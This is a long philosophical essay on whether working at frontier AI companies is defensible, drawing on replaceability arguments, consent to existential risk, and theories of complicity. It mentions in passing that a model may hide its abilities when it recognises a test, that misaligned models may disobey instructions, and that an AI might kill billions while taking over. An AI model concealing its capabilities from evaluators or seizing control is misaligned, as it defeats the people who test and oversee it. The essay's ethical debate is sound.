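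Suppose a job does *G* of good and *H* of harm, but because the worker is replaceable, only a fraction *k* of each depends on her holding the job. Her effect is then *k*(*G* − *H*), which has the same sign as *G* − *H* whenever *k* is above zero. Replaceability can therefore make a harmful job less harmful, but can't make it good unless the good is harder to replace than the harm.

A worker can sometimes consistently claim that she is replaceable in her job but would do good that her replacement would not. MacAskill's Sophie, for example, is an ordinary engineer but an unusually generous donor. A researcher could likewise be average at training models but unusually willing to object when a test result looks bad. She needs to identify the trait that sets her apart from the person who would replace her, then check that the good she expects to do comes from that trait. The argument "I'm a brilliant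 engineer, so the company will listen to me about safety" fails because her brilliance would also make the models arrive sooner.

The trait that sets a worker apart from her likely replacement is usually her values, and values can change on the job. In response to the objection that well-paid colleagues might corrupt an idealistic donor, MacAskill suggests that she announce her plans publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or bind herself by a legal deed. This works tolerably well for donations, which can be counted, but it is harder to bind oneself to stay as worried about AI as one is today. 80,000 Hours reports warnings from people it consulted that staff may come to take the risks less seriously simply because their colleagues take them less seriously. It also notes that some staff find the pay makes it hard to leave when they think they should. If an engineer's skills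 are replaceable and she joins for the sake of her conscience, her case for joining depends entirely on her values, which are what the company is most likely to change.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that replaceability can free people to turn down beneficial work. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* he describes Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for the approval of a drug that would help premature babies, or do laboratory research she would enjoy more. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so Cholbi thinks she may decline. He thinks she owes the world only her fair share, which the research would cover. But he limits this freedom to jobs that aren't wrong in themselves, and he counts causing significant harm among the things that make a job wrong. Gina's case therefore supports an AI safety researcher who would rather write novels, but not a capabilities researcher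 who thinks her work endangers everyone.

### The case for joining

80,000 Hours thinks that some jobs at frontier companies are probably among the most useful anywhere for people who fit them, but that the overwhelming majority speed up AI. Its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, therefore distinguishes between roles, and favours technical safety research, some AI governance work, information security, and writing the rules a company follows before it releases a model. Few people have the skills for these jobs, so a good candidate is harder to replace than one would expect from the number of applicants. People inside these companies also get stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would outside, and somebody drafting a safety policy can talk to the people who must follow it.

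The guide advises against most other roles, from building larger models to marketing and human resources, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. Its main concern about scaling up models is that this work speeds up AI development most. It considers work after the initial training, such as fine-tuning and building applications, less harmful in this respect. That ranking may be out of date, since companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training to make their models more capable.

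Its general rule is to avoid work whose main effect is to bring transformative AI sooner, but it doesn't treat the rule as absolute. One reason is that slowing research now might not slow it later. If computer chips keep accumulating in the meantime, progress could be sudden once research resumes, leaving people less time to adapt. Another reason is that an unusually responsible company might leave less room for reckless ones. This is the same argument the founders make, and it is no stronger here.

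*Several promising software engineers have asked me* is blunter, and always answers "No" to people wondering whether to join a frontier laboratory. On this view, these laboratories mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, and none of them is on track to solve the hard problems of making such machines safe. 80,000 Hours would grant much of that about the companies as a whole. But "No" follows for every job only if safety work inside does too little good to make up for the help it gives the company, and that balance surely differs between a security engineer and someone who trains models.

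Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explained that this might be the best way for him to help, though he wasn't confident of it. The job, working on Claude's character and constitution, suited his training in philosophy. He raised the serious objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from models that disobey their instructions, so better instructions may not help much. He gave that some weight but still thought the work was worth trying. After years of writing about AI safety from a distance, he also wanted to see what it would take to put his ideas into practice.

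His best guess is that Anthropic does more good than harm. When he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, it seems worse to him. He adds that anyone imagining this should also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is the replaceability calculation for a whole company and is very hard to do.

But Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on the answer. He thinks that by default a worker strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. Particular work can reduce that harm, though. If a company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe without him and 1.9 with him, it is harmful either way, but his working there makes everyone slightly safer. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he thinks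 they are right to be there, judging by moral rules as well as results.

The argument is convincing when judged by consequences, because an employee is responsible for the difference he makes, and his effect can be good even when the company's is bad. On moral rules, Carlsmith offers a fairly strong intuition about people he knows and says he won't try to settle the matter. He gives deontologists who don't share that intuition no argument for changing their minds.

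He acknowledged that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. He also acknowledged that outsiders might think he endorses more than he does. Before joining, he agreed with the company that he could publish without its approval, except about his own work there. Such an agreement protects what sets him apart from whoever else might have had the job, but most applicants will not be able to negotiate one.

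### When the replacement is an AI model

The theory assumes that if one person turns down a job, another person will do it. That is becoming less true at frontier AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own.

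AI models affect replaceability in two opposite ways. They can substitute for a departing worker, which makes her easier to replace. In the elasticity formula, a ready supply of agents has the same effect as a much larger *Es*. If *Es* rose from 0.5 to 9 while *Ed* stayed at 1, the share of work lost when someone withdrew would fall from two thirds to a tenth. But agents also increase how much each person gets done. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. When someone who directs that much work leaves, more work is lost, unless a colleague can take over directing it.

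Which effect is larger depends on the work she does. OpenAI says its models, under human direction, can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue. From early 2026 to the summer, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So an engineer who mainly runs experiments designed by others is getting easier to replace every month, while a researcher who decides which experiments are worth running has so far not become easier to replace.

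OpenAI's experience suggests that freed computing power is soon reused. In August the company restricted where staff could run Astra, a new model that might have had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed. Restricting a model is different from losing a researcher, but if computing power is what limits progress, a researcher's share will probably go to her colleagues when she resigns. The company then loses only the difference between her ideas for using it and theirs.

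The same kind of replacement could happen in safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods are scored by how much they close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power over 800 hours of combined running time. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic also tested its models on 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time, though testing only on human mistakes favored the model.

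A safety researcher whose strength is running well-specified experiments should therefore expect his presence to do less good over time, much as the capabilities engineer should expect hers to do less harm. The contributions that are hardest to replace will be choosing problems, noticing when a result won't hold up, and being someone the company has to persuade. Human replacements might have balked at a dangerous project or warned the public about it, and a company that uses AI agents instead has fewer people who could.

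Someone who takes a capabilities job now to gain influence over safety later is also assuming that the influence will still be there. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". If that is right, the harm of a capabilities job comes first and is fairly certain, while the good meant to justify it depends on the company still needing the worker in a few years.

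## The objection that no company may impose this risk on everyone

Founders and employees who appeal to replaceability ask whether their presence makes a catastrophe less likely. Many critics think they should also ask whether everyone else has consented. Eight billion people would bear the risk, and hardly any have agreed to it or asked for the benefits.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. Altman had no reliable estimate of the danger, eight billion lives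 were at stake instead of four, and he hadn't asked the people he was putting at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences gave Altman an even stronger duty to hold back.

The example is weaker than it seems, because jumping the bridge is a bad deal even for passengers who don't mind whether anyone asks them. Someone with 40 years left to live would give up nearly five months of life on average (1% of 40 years) to save five minutes. Advanced AI might offer a far larger benefit. A fairer test would be a taxi in which one passenger is having a heart attack and the only hospital is across the canal. Jumping might then be a sensible gamble, but the driver should still ask the others first. The part of the objection that concerns consent therefore holds even if AI's benefits are enormous.

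Some people think the benefits of advanced AI would be enormous. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone alive will die anyway and that only advanced AI could plausibly prevent this, so even a substantial risk of extinction is worth taking. A commenter under a post by Häggström would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance that everyone lives well for 1,000 years. If success meant living that long, a person with 40 years left who cared only about the length of her own life should accept any risk below 96%. She is entitled to take that bet for herself, but her neighbour may prefer 40 fairly safe years with his children. The commenter also remarked, correctly, that most historic decisions were made without consent or a vote, but very few of those decisions could have killed everybody.

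### A rule for people who might be wrong

William Saunders worked for three years on the OpenAI teams that were preparing to control AI smarter than people, and resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". He wouldn't accept benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms, but he might accept benefits ten times as large if independent reviewers had checked the case and the people making it were confident that their estimate wasn't off by a factor of ten. He thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom is probably too high.

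Saunders describes this as closer to rule consequentialism, which asks what rules would be good for people in a given position to adopt, than to pure act consequentialism, which asks which act would have the best results. He argues that someone inside an AI company may be biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated, and can then find a plausible argument for almost anything. So even people who care only about results have a reason to want something like a constraint.

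Both men cite the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Saunders could accept the test because he thinks their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less convinced, because the physicists ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". He sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model although the report concluded only that it was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and that the risks needed more research.

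Even if Häggström is right about 1945, the physicists had a theory that let them estimate the danger, whereas AI developers rely mostly on testing. Häggström objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model may hide its abilities when it recognises a test. He puts the burden of proof on the developers, and considers it "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful safety guarantees. He grants that "someone else will" partly explains why they do it, but denies that it excuses them.

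### Driving, toast and Russian roulette

The usual reply is that a ban on imposing risk would ban nearly everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying. If every resident had a veto, nobody could drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls the result "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. A deontologist who objects to frontier AI on these grounds needs to explain why her objection doesn't also forbid driving.

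One repair is to forbid only risks above some threshold of probability. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, shows how hard it is to set such a threshold. Suppose it is one in 500,000. A man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, mixes the gun with 99,999 empty ones, picks one at random and fires it at a sleeping stranger. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is under the threshold, yet firing is plainly wrong. A threshold can also permit a risk that is spread across many people. If a factory owner tips poison into a river and each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, nobody's risk is over the threshold, but the chance that he harms somebody is above 60%.

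Another repair treats every risk, however small, as an infringement of people's rights, though one that good enough reasons can justify. But making toast carries a tiny risk of burning down the neighbour's house, and if wanting toast is reason enough to infringe the neighbour's rights, those rights can't be worth much. Smith's own approach depends partly on how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. Roughly, a toaster has to malfunction badly to kill a neighbour, but a loaded gun can kill by working normally. If nobody can yet make a superintelligence do what its makers want, one that ignores them seems closer to the gun, because its behaviour wouldn't be abnormal.

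All these puzzles concern very small risks, so they don't help anyone who thinks the risk from AI is large. The chance of death in ordinary Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver is about 17%, which is within Amodei's range of 10% to 25% for an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the danger at one in a billion can reasonably compare building AI to making toast, but most of the founders can't, because they think the danger is far greater.

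A company might answer that its own share of the risk is much smaller than the total, or that the risk from its next model is smaller still. But a threshold that every company can apply to every model separately hardly limits the total risk, as Häggström's discussion of the "Faust parameter" shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson invented the term for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and gave his own as 2%. If developers accepted a 2% risk for each new model, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 releases, since 0.98 multiplied by itself 35 times is about 0.49. This calculation assumes that the releases are independent, which is too simple, because each one that goes well provides some information about the next.

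### Would a fair exchange or a vote be enough?

Driving seems acceptable partly because drivers impose risks on each other and all get to use the roads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that imposing a risk on someone can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. People in such a system can exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

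Few people can impose a comparable risk on Altman in return, so what they receive in exchange would have to be benefits. If AI cured most diseases and the cures reached everyone, a sick person in a poor country might be better off despite some danger. But her share of the benefits currently depends largely on what companies choose to sell or give away. Governments could make the exchange fairer by securing that share in advance.

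*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a stricter condition, that it is wrong to impose risks of harm that nobody could realistically repair. Taken literally, this would also rule out driving, because nobody can repair a death. But after a fatal road accident, other people can still support the family and redesign the junction, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

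Häggström thinks AI companies need collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025 he found neither condition met. He doesn't require each person's consent, as medicine does for treatment, because large engineering projects would be impossible if everyone affected could veto them. He thinks the companies need collective consent even if nobody dies, because their success would transform everyone's work.

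The companies' defenders can answer that elected governments know what the companies are doing and allow it. This is a form of consent, but a weak one if candidates never put the question to voters, and American voters can't consent for Brazilians. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signatories were self-selected, and an informed electorate might decide differently, but it would be hard to argue that the public has already consented.

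Frontier AI could pass this test more easily than the others. A legislature could set a maximum level of risk and require evidence that a model falls below it. The majority would still expose a minority to danger, as it does when it approves a nuclear power station, and a very strict deontologist might object in both cases.

Until such a process exists, Saunders wants companies to seek authority as broad and legitimate as they can, and at least to involve people with no money or power at stake. He recalls that when OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one in the highest risk category. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the danger. But the chief executive still had the main say over whether a model was safe enough.

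### If the company makes everyone safer

MacAskill's argument about the petrochemical engineer offers a different defence. If a careful company would lower everyone's risk by entering, nearly all the people it supposedly wrongs would prefer that to its staying out, if those were the only two options. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 16% if the company stays out and 15% if it enters. Entering lowers each person's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point, which saves 80 million of eight billion lives on average.

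MacAskill compares such cases to a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one man whom someone else would have killed anyway, so nobody is worse off if he shoots. Williams told the story to criticise utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably shoot.

The totals of 15% and 16% don't show whether the company is in Jim's position. Here are two ways of reaching those totals, counted in possible futures out of 100.

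| | Company only rescues | Company rescues and kills |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone dies either way** | 15 | 10 |
| **Everyone dies only if the company stays out** | 1 | 6 |
| **Everyone dies only if the company enters** | 0 | 5 |
| **Everyone survives either way** | 84 | 79 |

A company that only rescues people is like Jim, because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. A company that also kills is closer to the bomber in another of MacAskill's examples, who destroys a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. MacAskill accepts that harms count for more than benefits of the same size, so the benefit has to be much greater than the harm. It would be wrong, for example, to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians. The company rescues everyone in six futures and kills everyone in five, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. To get the same one-point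 gain with Saunders's margin of ten to one, the futures in which it kills people who would otherwise have lived could make up no more than about one in 900.

The company has a better defense than the bomber because the people it endangers are the same people it protects, whereas the civilians near the factory die for the sake of others. It is more like a surgeon whose operation cuts a patient's chance of dying from 16% to 15%, but occasionally kills someone who would have recovered. Surgeons routinely perform such operations, but they ask the patient first, unless the patient is unconscious and they have to guess what the patient would want. The company can't substitute a guess for asking, because humanity is able to answer.

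People might also refuse an offer that improves their odds. They might not want a private company to hold so much power, or they might reject the choice between 15% and 16% and ask for every company to stop. People inside the companies may misjudge what others would accept. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) contends that the moral views of people in these companies are far from representative, and that many lean towards utilitarianism.

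Hypothetical consent still has some moral weight. If the figures are right and there is no third option, a deontologist who tells the company to stay out is asking everyone to accept a higher chance of death so that the company doesn't wrong them. Many of the people she wants to protect would find that perverse.

But the figures may well be wrong. If the true risk without the company is 14%, its entry causes 80 million deaths on average instead of preventing them, and the same people would tell it to stay out. Honest errors in both directions tend to cancel out, so uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the argument, but the people making the estimate usually want to build the company. Amodei's range for the chance of catastrophe is 15 points wide, and a bias of little more than one point would reverse the conclusion.

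MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied Nazi soldiers and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Nearly everyone admires him for it. MacAskill stresses that Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. The example therefore supports a person who takes a job in order to do the harmful part badly much more than it supports a frontier company, which tries to make its models as capable as it can.

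### When enough is at stake

Threshold deontologists, who think moral constraints can give way when enough is at stake, might still let the company proceed. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example that killing one person to save three is wrong, but killing one to save billions is permissible. Even Robert Nozick, who defended rights more strictly than most philosophers, allowed that infringing them might be permissible to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

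Extinction surely qualifies as a catastrophe, so a founder can argue that preventing it justifies setting the constraint aside, but a critic can reply that the founder is risking that same extinction. Killing one person to save billions does little harm compared with the benefit, whereas a company that enters the race may either cause or prevent the death of everyone.

The answer then depends on which kind of threshold she accepts. If the constraint gives way once the net gain is large enough, 80 million lives must be enough. If it gives way only when the benefit is many times the harm, a company that rescues people in six futures and kills them in five falls far short. The second version seems closer to what most people believe. Few would approve of killing 400 million people to save 480 million others, although the net gain is again 80 million. The founder's best reply is that he isn't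 sacrificing some people for others, but that brings him back to the surgeon example and the need to ask permission.

An exception for emergencies also covers only what the emergency requires. Saunders thinks a company that says it must race should write down the conditions under which it would stop, and should try negotiating even if it expects to fail, because trying has little downside compared with racing. A founder who hasn't tried the alternatives can't yet claim that breaking the constraint is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

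### A million deaths in expectation

*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, led to a short exchange about responsibility on the forum LessWrong. One commenter suspected that Anthropic was responsible for more than a million deaths of people now alive "in expectation", meaning on average across possible futures. Its AI might kill billions while taking over, or thieves might steal its methods and build an AI that did. Theft of its models might also lead to huge wars fought with AI. The commenter thought that anyone with a non-consequentialist aversion to causing damage should therefore have a problem with working there.

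A million expected deaths equals only a one-in-8,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. The figure also doesn't subtract any lives the company saves. On average, a company that saves everyone in six futures out of 100 and kills everyone in five saves a net 80 million lives, but a deontologist can still hold it responsible for the 400 million deaths it causes. Anthropic could therefore make the world safer overall and still be responsible for far more than a million expected deaths.

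Another commenter replied that this was "just the paralysis argument", an argument that goes further than the worry about road accidents. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, point out that a drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive a child and so which child they have. That child and its descendants will cause some deaths and prevent others, none of which the driver can foresee. If harms count for more than equal benefits, the driver should apparently stay at home and do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way for deontologists to avoid this conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

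The argument doesn't fully apply to Anthropic. The driver has no more reason to expect deaths than lives saved, and no idea how either would come about, whereas Anthropic's leaders have publicly described the danger in some detail. Someone in the exchange conceded roughly this point, saying the case against Anthropic was a bit stronger than the usual paralysis argument.

Someone then replied that the objection was weaker after all, because most Anthropic employees aren't causing the possible deaths and are "just participating in a process that might cause deaths". Whether merely participating makes a person less responsible is a question about complicity. An engineer can at least offer mere participation as a defence, but a founder would find that much harder because she set up the process.

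## Complicity in a harm that would happen anyway

An engineer who says she is merely participating in a dangerous project admits that the project is dangerous but denies that much of the blame is hers. To test that denial, suppose the objectors are right that it is wrong for any company to build superintelligence under present conditions. Suppose too that her company would build the same model on the same day without her. She has then made nobody worse off. Many people would still say she has some share in what the company does, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

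### Glover's chemical weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better to abandon the research but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover, who judged acts by their results, found this argument hard to answer. He also found it alarming, because somebody will always take the job of hired killer or gas chamber attendant.

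Sometimes the excuse is only that one person's effect is small. But an effect can seem small just because the whole problem is large. A gift that saves one person from a famine does as much good as saving one person anywhere else, however many others are starving.

Other effects really are too small to notice, and Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold. A candidate whose opponent has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, so a vote affects who wins only if it tips the balance. A power shortage has only what he calls a discrimination threshold, the point at which people can notice a difference. Someone who leaves a heater on might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is a real loss even though nobody notices it, and every additional heater adds to it.

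To show why such losses count, Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so when they raid the village again, each bandit takes one bean from every villager's plate of 100 beans. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if 100 acts together do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it.

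AI progress is probably more like the blackout than the election. Suppose that 3,000 people at a company together bring dangerous AI forward by a year, or about three hours each on average. If that AI then killed everyone, the average employee would have shortened eight billion lives by three hours each, a total of about 2.7 million years. This estimate assumes that progress rises smoothly with the number of staff, and it ignores replacement. If someone equally good would take the engineer's place, everybody loses the three hours either way.

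Glover thinks the popular retort "What if everyone did the same?" achieves little, because "the same" has to mean taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position took the job, there would be no more weapons than before.

He puts more trust in the side effects of the choice. A scientist with a conscience who refused the job would look for useful work instead, whereas the runner-up probably doesn't choose jobs that way. If the scientist takes the job, colleagues who respect him will think better of weapons research. Anyone who took it might have that effect, but refusing on principle does a little for the moral climate of science in a way that being rejected doesn't. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, for example, made the news, and a rejected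 application would not have.

Small acts can also start what Glover calls spirals. When some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Resignations might spread in this way, and so might decisions to join, since each respected person who takes a job at a frontier company makes the next person's decision easier. Nobody can say in advance how many resignations or hires it would take to start a spiral.

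Glover admits that side effects don't always defeat the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might do more good by taking the weapons job. Most AI researchers have a weaker excuse than this scientist, because other employers want to hire them.

### Parfit on acts that do harm together

Glover looked for effects that the excuse overlooks, but Derek Parfit argued in the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong even if it has no such effects. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman makes a difference, given what the other does, so anyone who considers the acts one at a time must conclude that neither did wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He says each act is wrong because it is one of a set of acts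 that together harm someone, and he thinks any plausible moral theory should include this principle.

Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who is not to blame, because the victim would also have lived if Astaire and the two gunmen had all acted differently.

He then describes a case in which X tricks a man into drinking a slow, painful poison, and Y kills the man painlessly before it takes effect. In one version, Y would have killed him anyway, so the man would have lived only if both X and Y had acted differently, and both do wrong. In another, Y saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the man, and would not have done so if the man were not already dying. In that version the man would have lived if X alone had acted differently, and Parfit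 thinks Y does what he ought to do.

A frontier engineer has some claim to be like the Y who saves a life if she would stop as soon as reckless rivals stopped, and her work meanwhile protects people. If she would build the same models even without rivals, for the money or because the work interests her, other people's recklessness doesn't excuse her.

Parfit's argument is an imperfect fit for a worker who would be replaced, because both of his gunmen fire, whereas the runner-up for the job has only applied. If being ready to take the job is enough to put someone in the group responsible for the harm, a rejected applicant who goes on to write hospital software shares the blame for a model he never worked on. The argument works much better for the thousands of people already at the companies, because they are all contributing and no company could replace them all at once.

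Parfit adds that a person who has done the best she can alone may still have failed. If she belongs to a group that could do better by acting together, and she could persuade its members to do so, she ought to persuade them. An engineer who correctly concludes that her own resignation would change nothing should therefore find out how many colleagues would leave with her.

### Helping with a wrong and joining in one

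Philosophers disagree about whether a person has to contribute to a wrong to be complicit in it. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner thought a contribution was necessary. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007) he distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to it through a principal. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the tools help, even if the burglar could have got in without them.

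Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't make a sale, somebody else will. By trading, the dealer adds his own deals and prevents similar ones that his competitors would have made. Gardner denies that the two cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He can cite the deals he prevented to justify his own only if he sold arms in order to prevent them. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher can try to defend her work on the grounds that someone worse might have had her job only if she joined to keep that person out. She can't use this defence if she joined for the salary and noticed the fact later.

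Replaceability counts for more with Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, who treat complicity as a matter of degree. In their formula, Lepora and Goodin make a helper's blame depend on four things:

- how bad the wrong is
- whether the helper is responsible for helping, which requires that she acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what she was contributing to
- how much she contributes
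- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purposes

Someone who could not have known about a danger bears no blame for contributing to it. An engineer at a frontier AI company can hardly claim ignorance, since the heads of these companies have described the danger in public.

Lepora and Goodin measure the contribution in advance, partly by what they call centrality. This is the share of the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the help would be necessary. Suppose a company would train its next model without a certain engineer in 95 of 100 equally likely futures, and would fail without her in the other five. Her centrality is 5%. If nobody could replace her, it might be 60%. Being replaceable makes her less complicit, but it doesn't clear her. A back-up assassin counts as contributing even if the first assassin's shot kills, because the first assassin's gun might have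 jammed.

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, starts from the worry that if people are accountable only for the difference they make, nobody is accountable for many of the worst harms. Large organisations cause these harms, and hardly anyone inside them makes a difference alone. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Hundreds of planes started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people, and the city would have burned much the same without any one crew. But each crew intended to do its part, and Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable for it in some form, whatever difference they made.

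On Kutz's view, it does not matter who else would have taken the engineer's job, because she intended to do her part in building the model and did it. Kutz requires an intention to take part, not just knowledge of the project, but Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to people who participate knowingly, which might include the company's caterers. Lepora and Goodin also think that knowingly contributing is enough for complicity, but they could add that a caterer contributes so little that her blame is tiny.

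A variation on a New Zealand burglary case shows where Gardner's and Kutz's theories disagree. A man named Larkin overheard some people planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch for them without telling them. He arrived too late, and an appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. If he had arrived in time but never needed to shout a warning, he would still have had no effect on the burglary. He would then only have tried to help by Gardner's test, but would have taken part by Kutz's.

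Kutz's view is weak because "in some form" leaves a lot open. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, suggests that nobody should accuse a single Dresden airman of homicide, but that an airman who didn't care what had happened would be morally defective. The airman owes regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps some work for peace. That seems right, but it doesn't show that he should have refused to fly. Lepora and Goodin's theory has the opposite weakness. If every engineer at a company is replaceable, each can claim a centrality near zero, although the company could do nothing without its engineers.

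### A victim whom someone else was about to shoot

If a gunman murders a man whom a second gunman, acting independently, was about to shoot, no court would accept the defence that the victim was going to die anyway, and a moral theory that accepted it would be clearly wrong.

Gardner's theory passes this test because it treats the killer as a principal, who can't offset the murder he committed against the one the other man would have committed. Lepora and Goodin let replaceability reduce blame only for people who help with somebody else's wrong, so it doesn't reduce the killer's. Kutz's principle doesn't apply to the killer, because he joined no shared project, but he is still responsible for his own act. If both gunmen belonged to a gang that had planned the murder, Kutz would also hold the one who didn't fire accountable for the death.

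The case is less clear for a friend who hands the killer a pistol when another is lying on the table. Lepora and Goodin would blame him less than someone who handed over the only gun in town. Gardner would ask whether he handed it over to prevent something worse.

A replaceable engineer would like to compare herself to the friend and the company to the killer, since she only supplies a means that it could have got elsewhere. But a company can train a model only through people, and Lepora and Goodin think that people whose acts partly constitute a wrong are co-principals, who commit it themselves. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their categories, counts the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery as co-principals, along with consultants who customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. If training the model is the wrong, the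 people who train it are probably co-principals too, and being replaceable would then not excuse them even on the theory most favourable to replaceable helpers.

### Training, recruitment, policy and safety

By Kutz's test, everyone who trains a model has joined the project, but Lepora and Goodin would still distinguish those who make the plan from those who follow it. They describe two scientists who work on a nuclear bomb. One helps to design the project, and the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but in very different roles. The researcher who decides how to build the next model is like the first scientist, and many of her colleagues are like the second.

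A recruiter doesn't work on the models herself, so she is a helper, and Lepora and Goodin's discount applies to her if another recruiter would have found the same people. But she can't treat the supply of replacements as independent of her own work, because when an engineer says the company would fill his post in a fortnight, he is assuming that recruiters would fill it. She also contributes much more when she persuades someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field than when she wins a candidate from a rival. Kutz's test is simpler to apply, since she means to staff the project and succeeds.

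Policy work varies too much for a single verdict. A lobbyist who defeats a workable safety law contributes to every model that the law would have stopped. Lepora and Goodin give extra weight to acts that are hard to reverse, and a legislature may not return to the subject for years. A colleague at the same company might help such a law pass and so reduce the harm. By Kutz's test, each person's complicity depends on whether she means to help the company build its models. Someone who works to pass a law that would halt her own employer's next model is at least not doing her part in building it.

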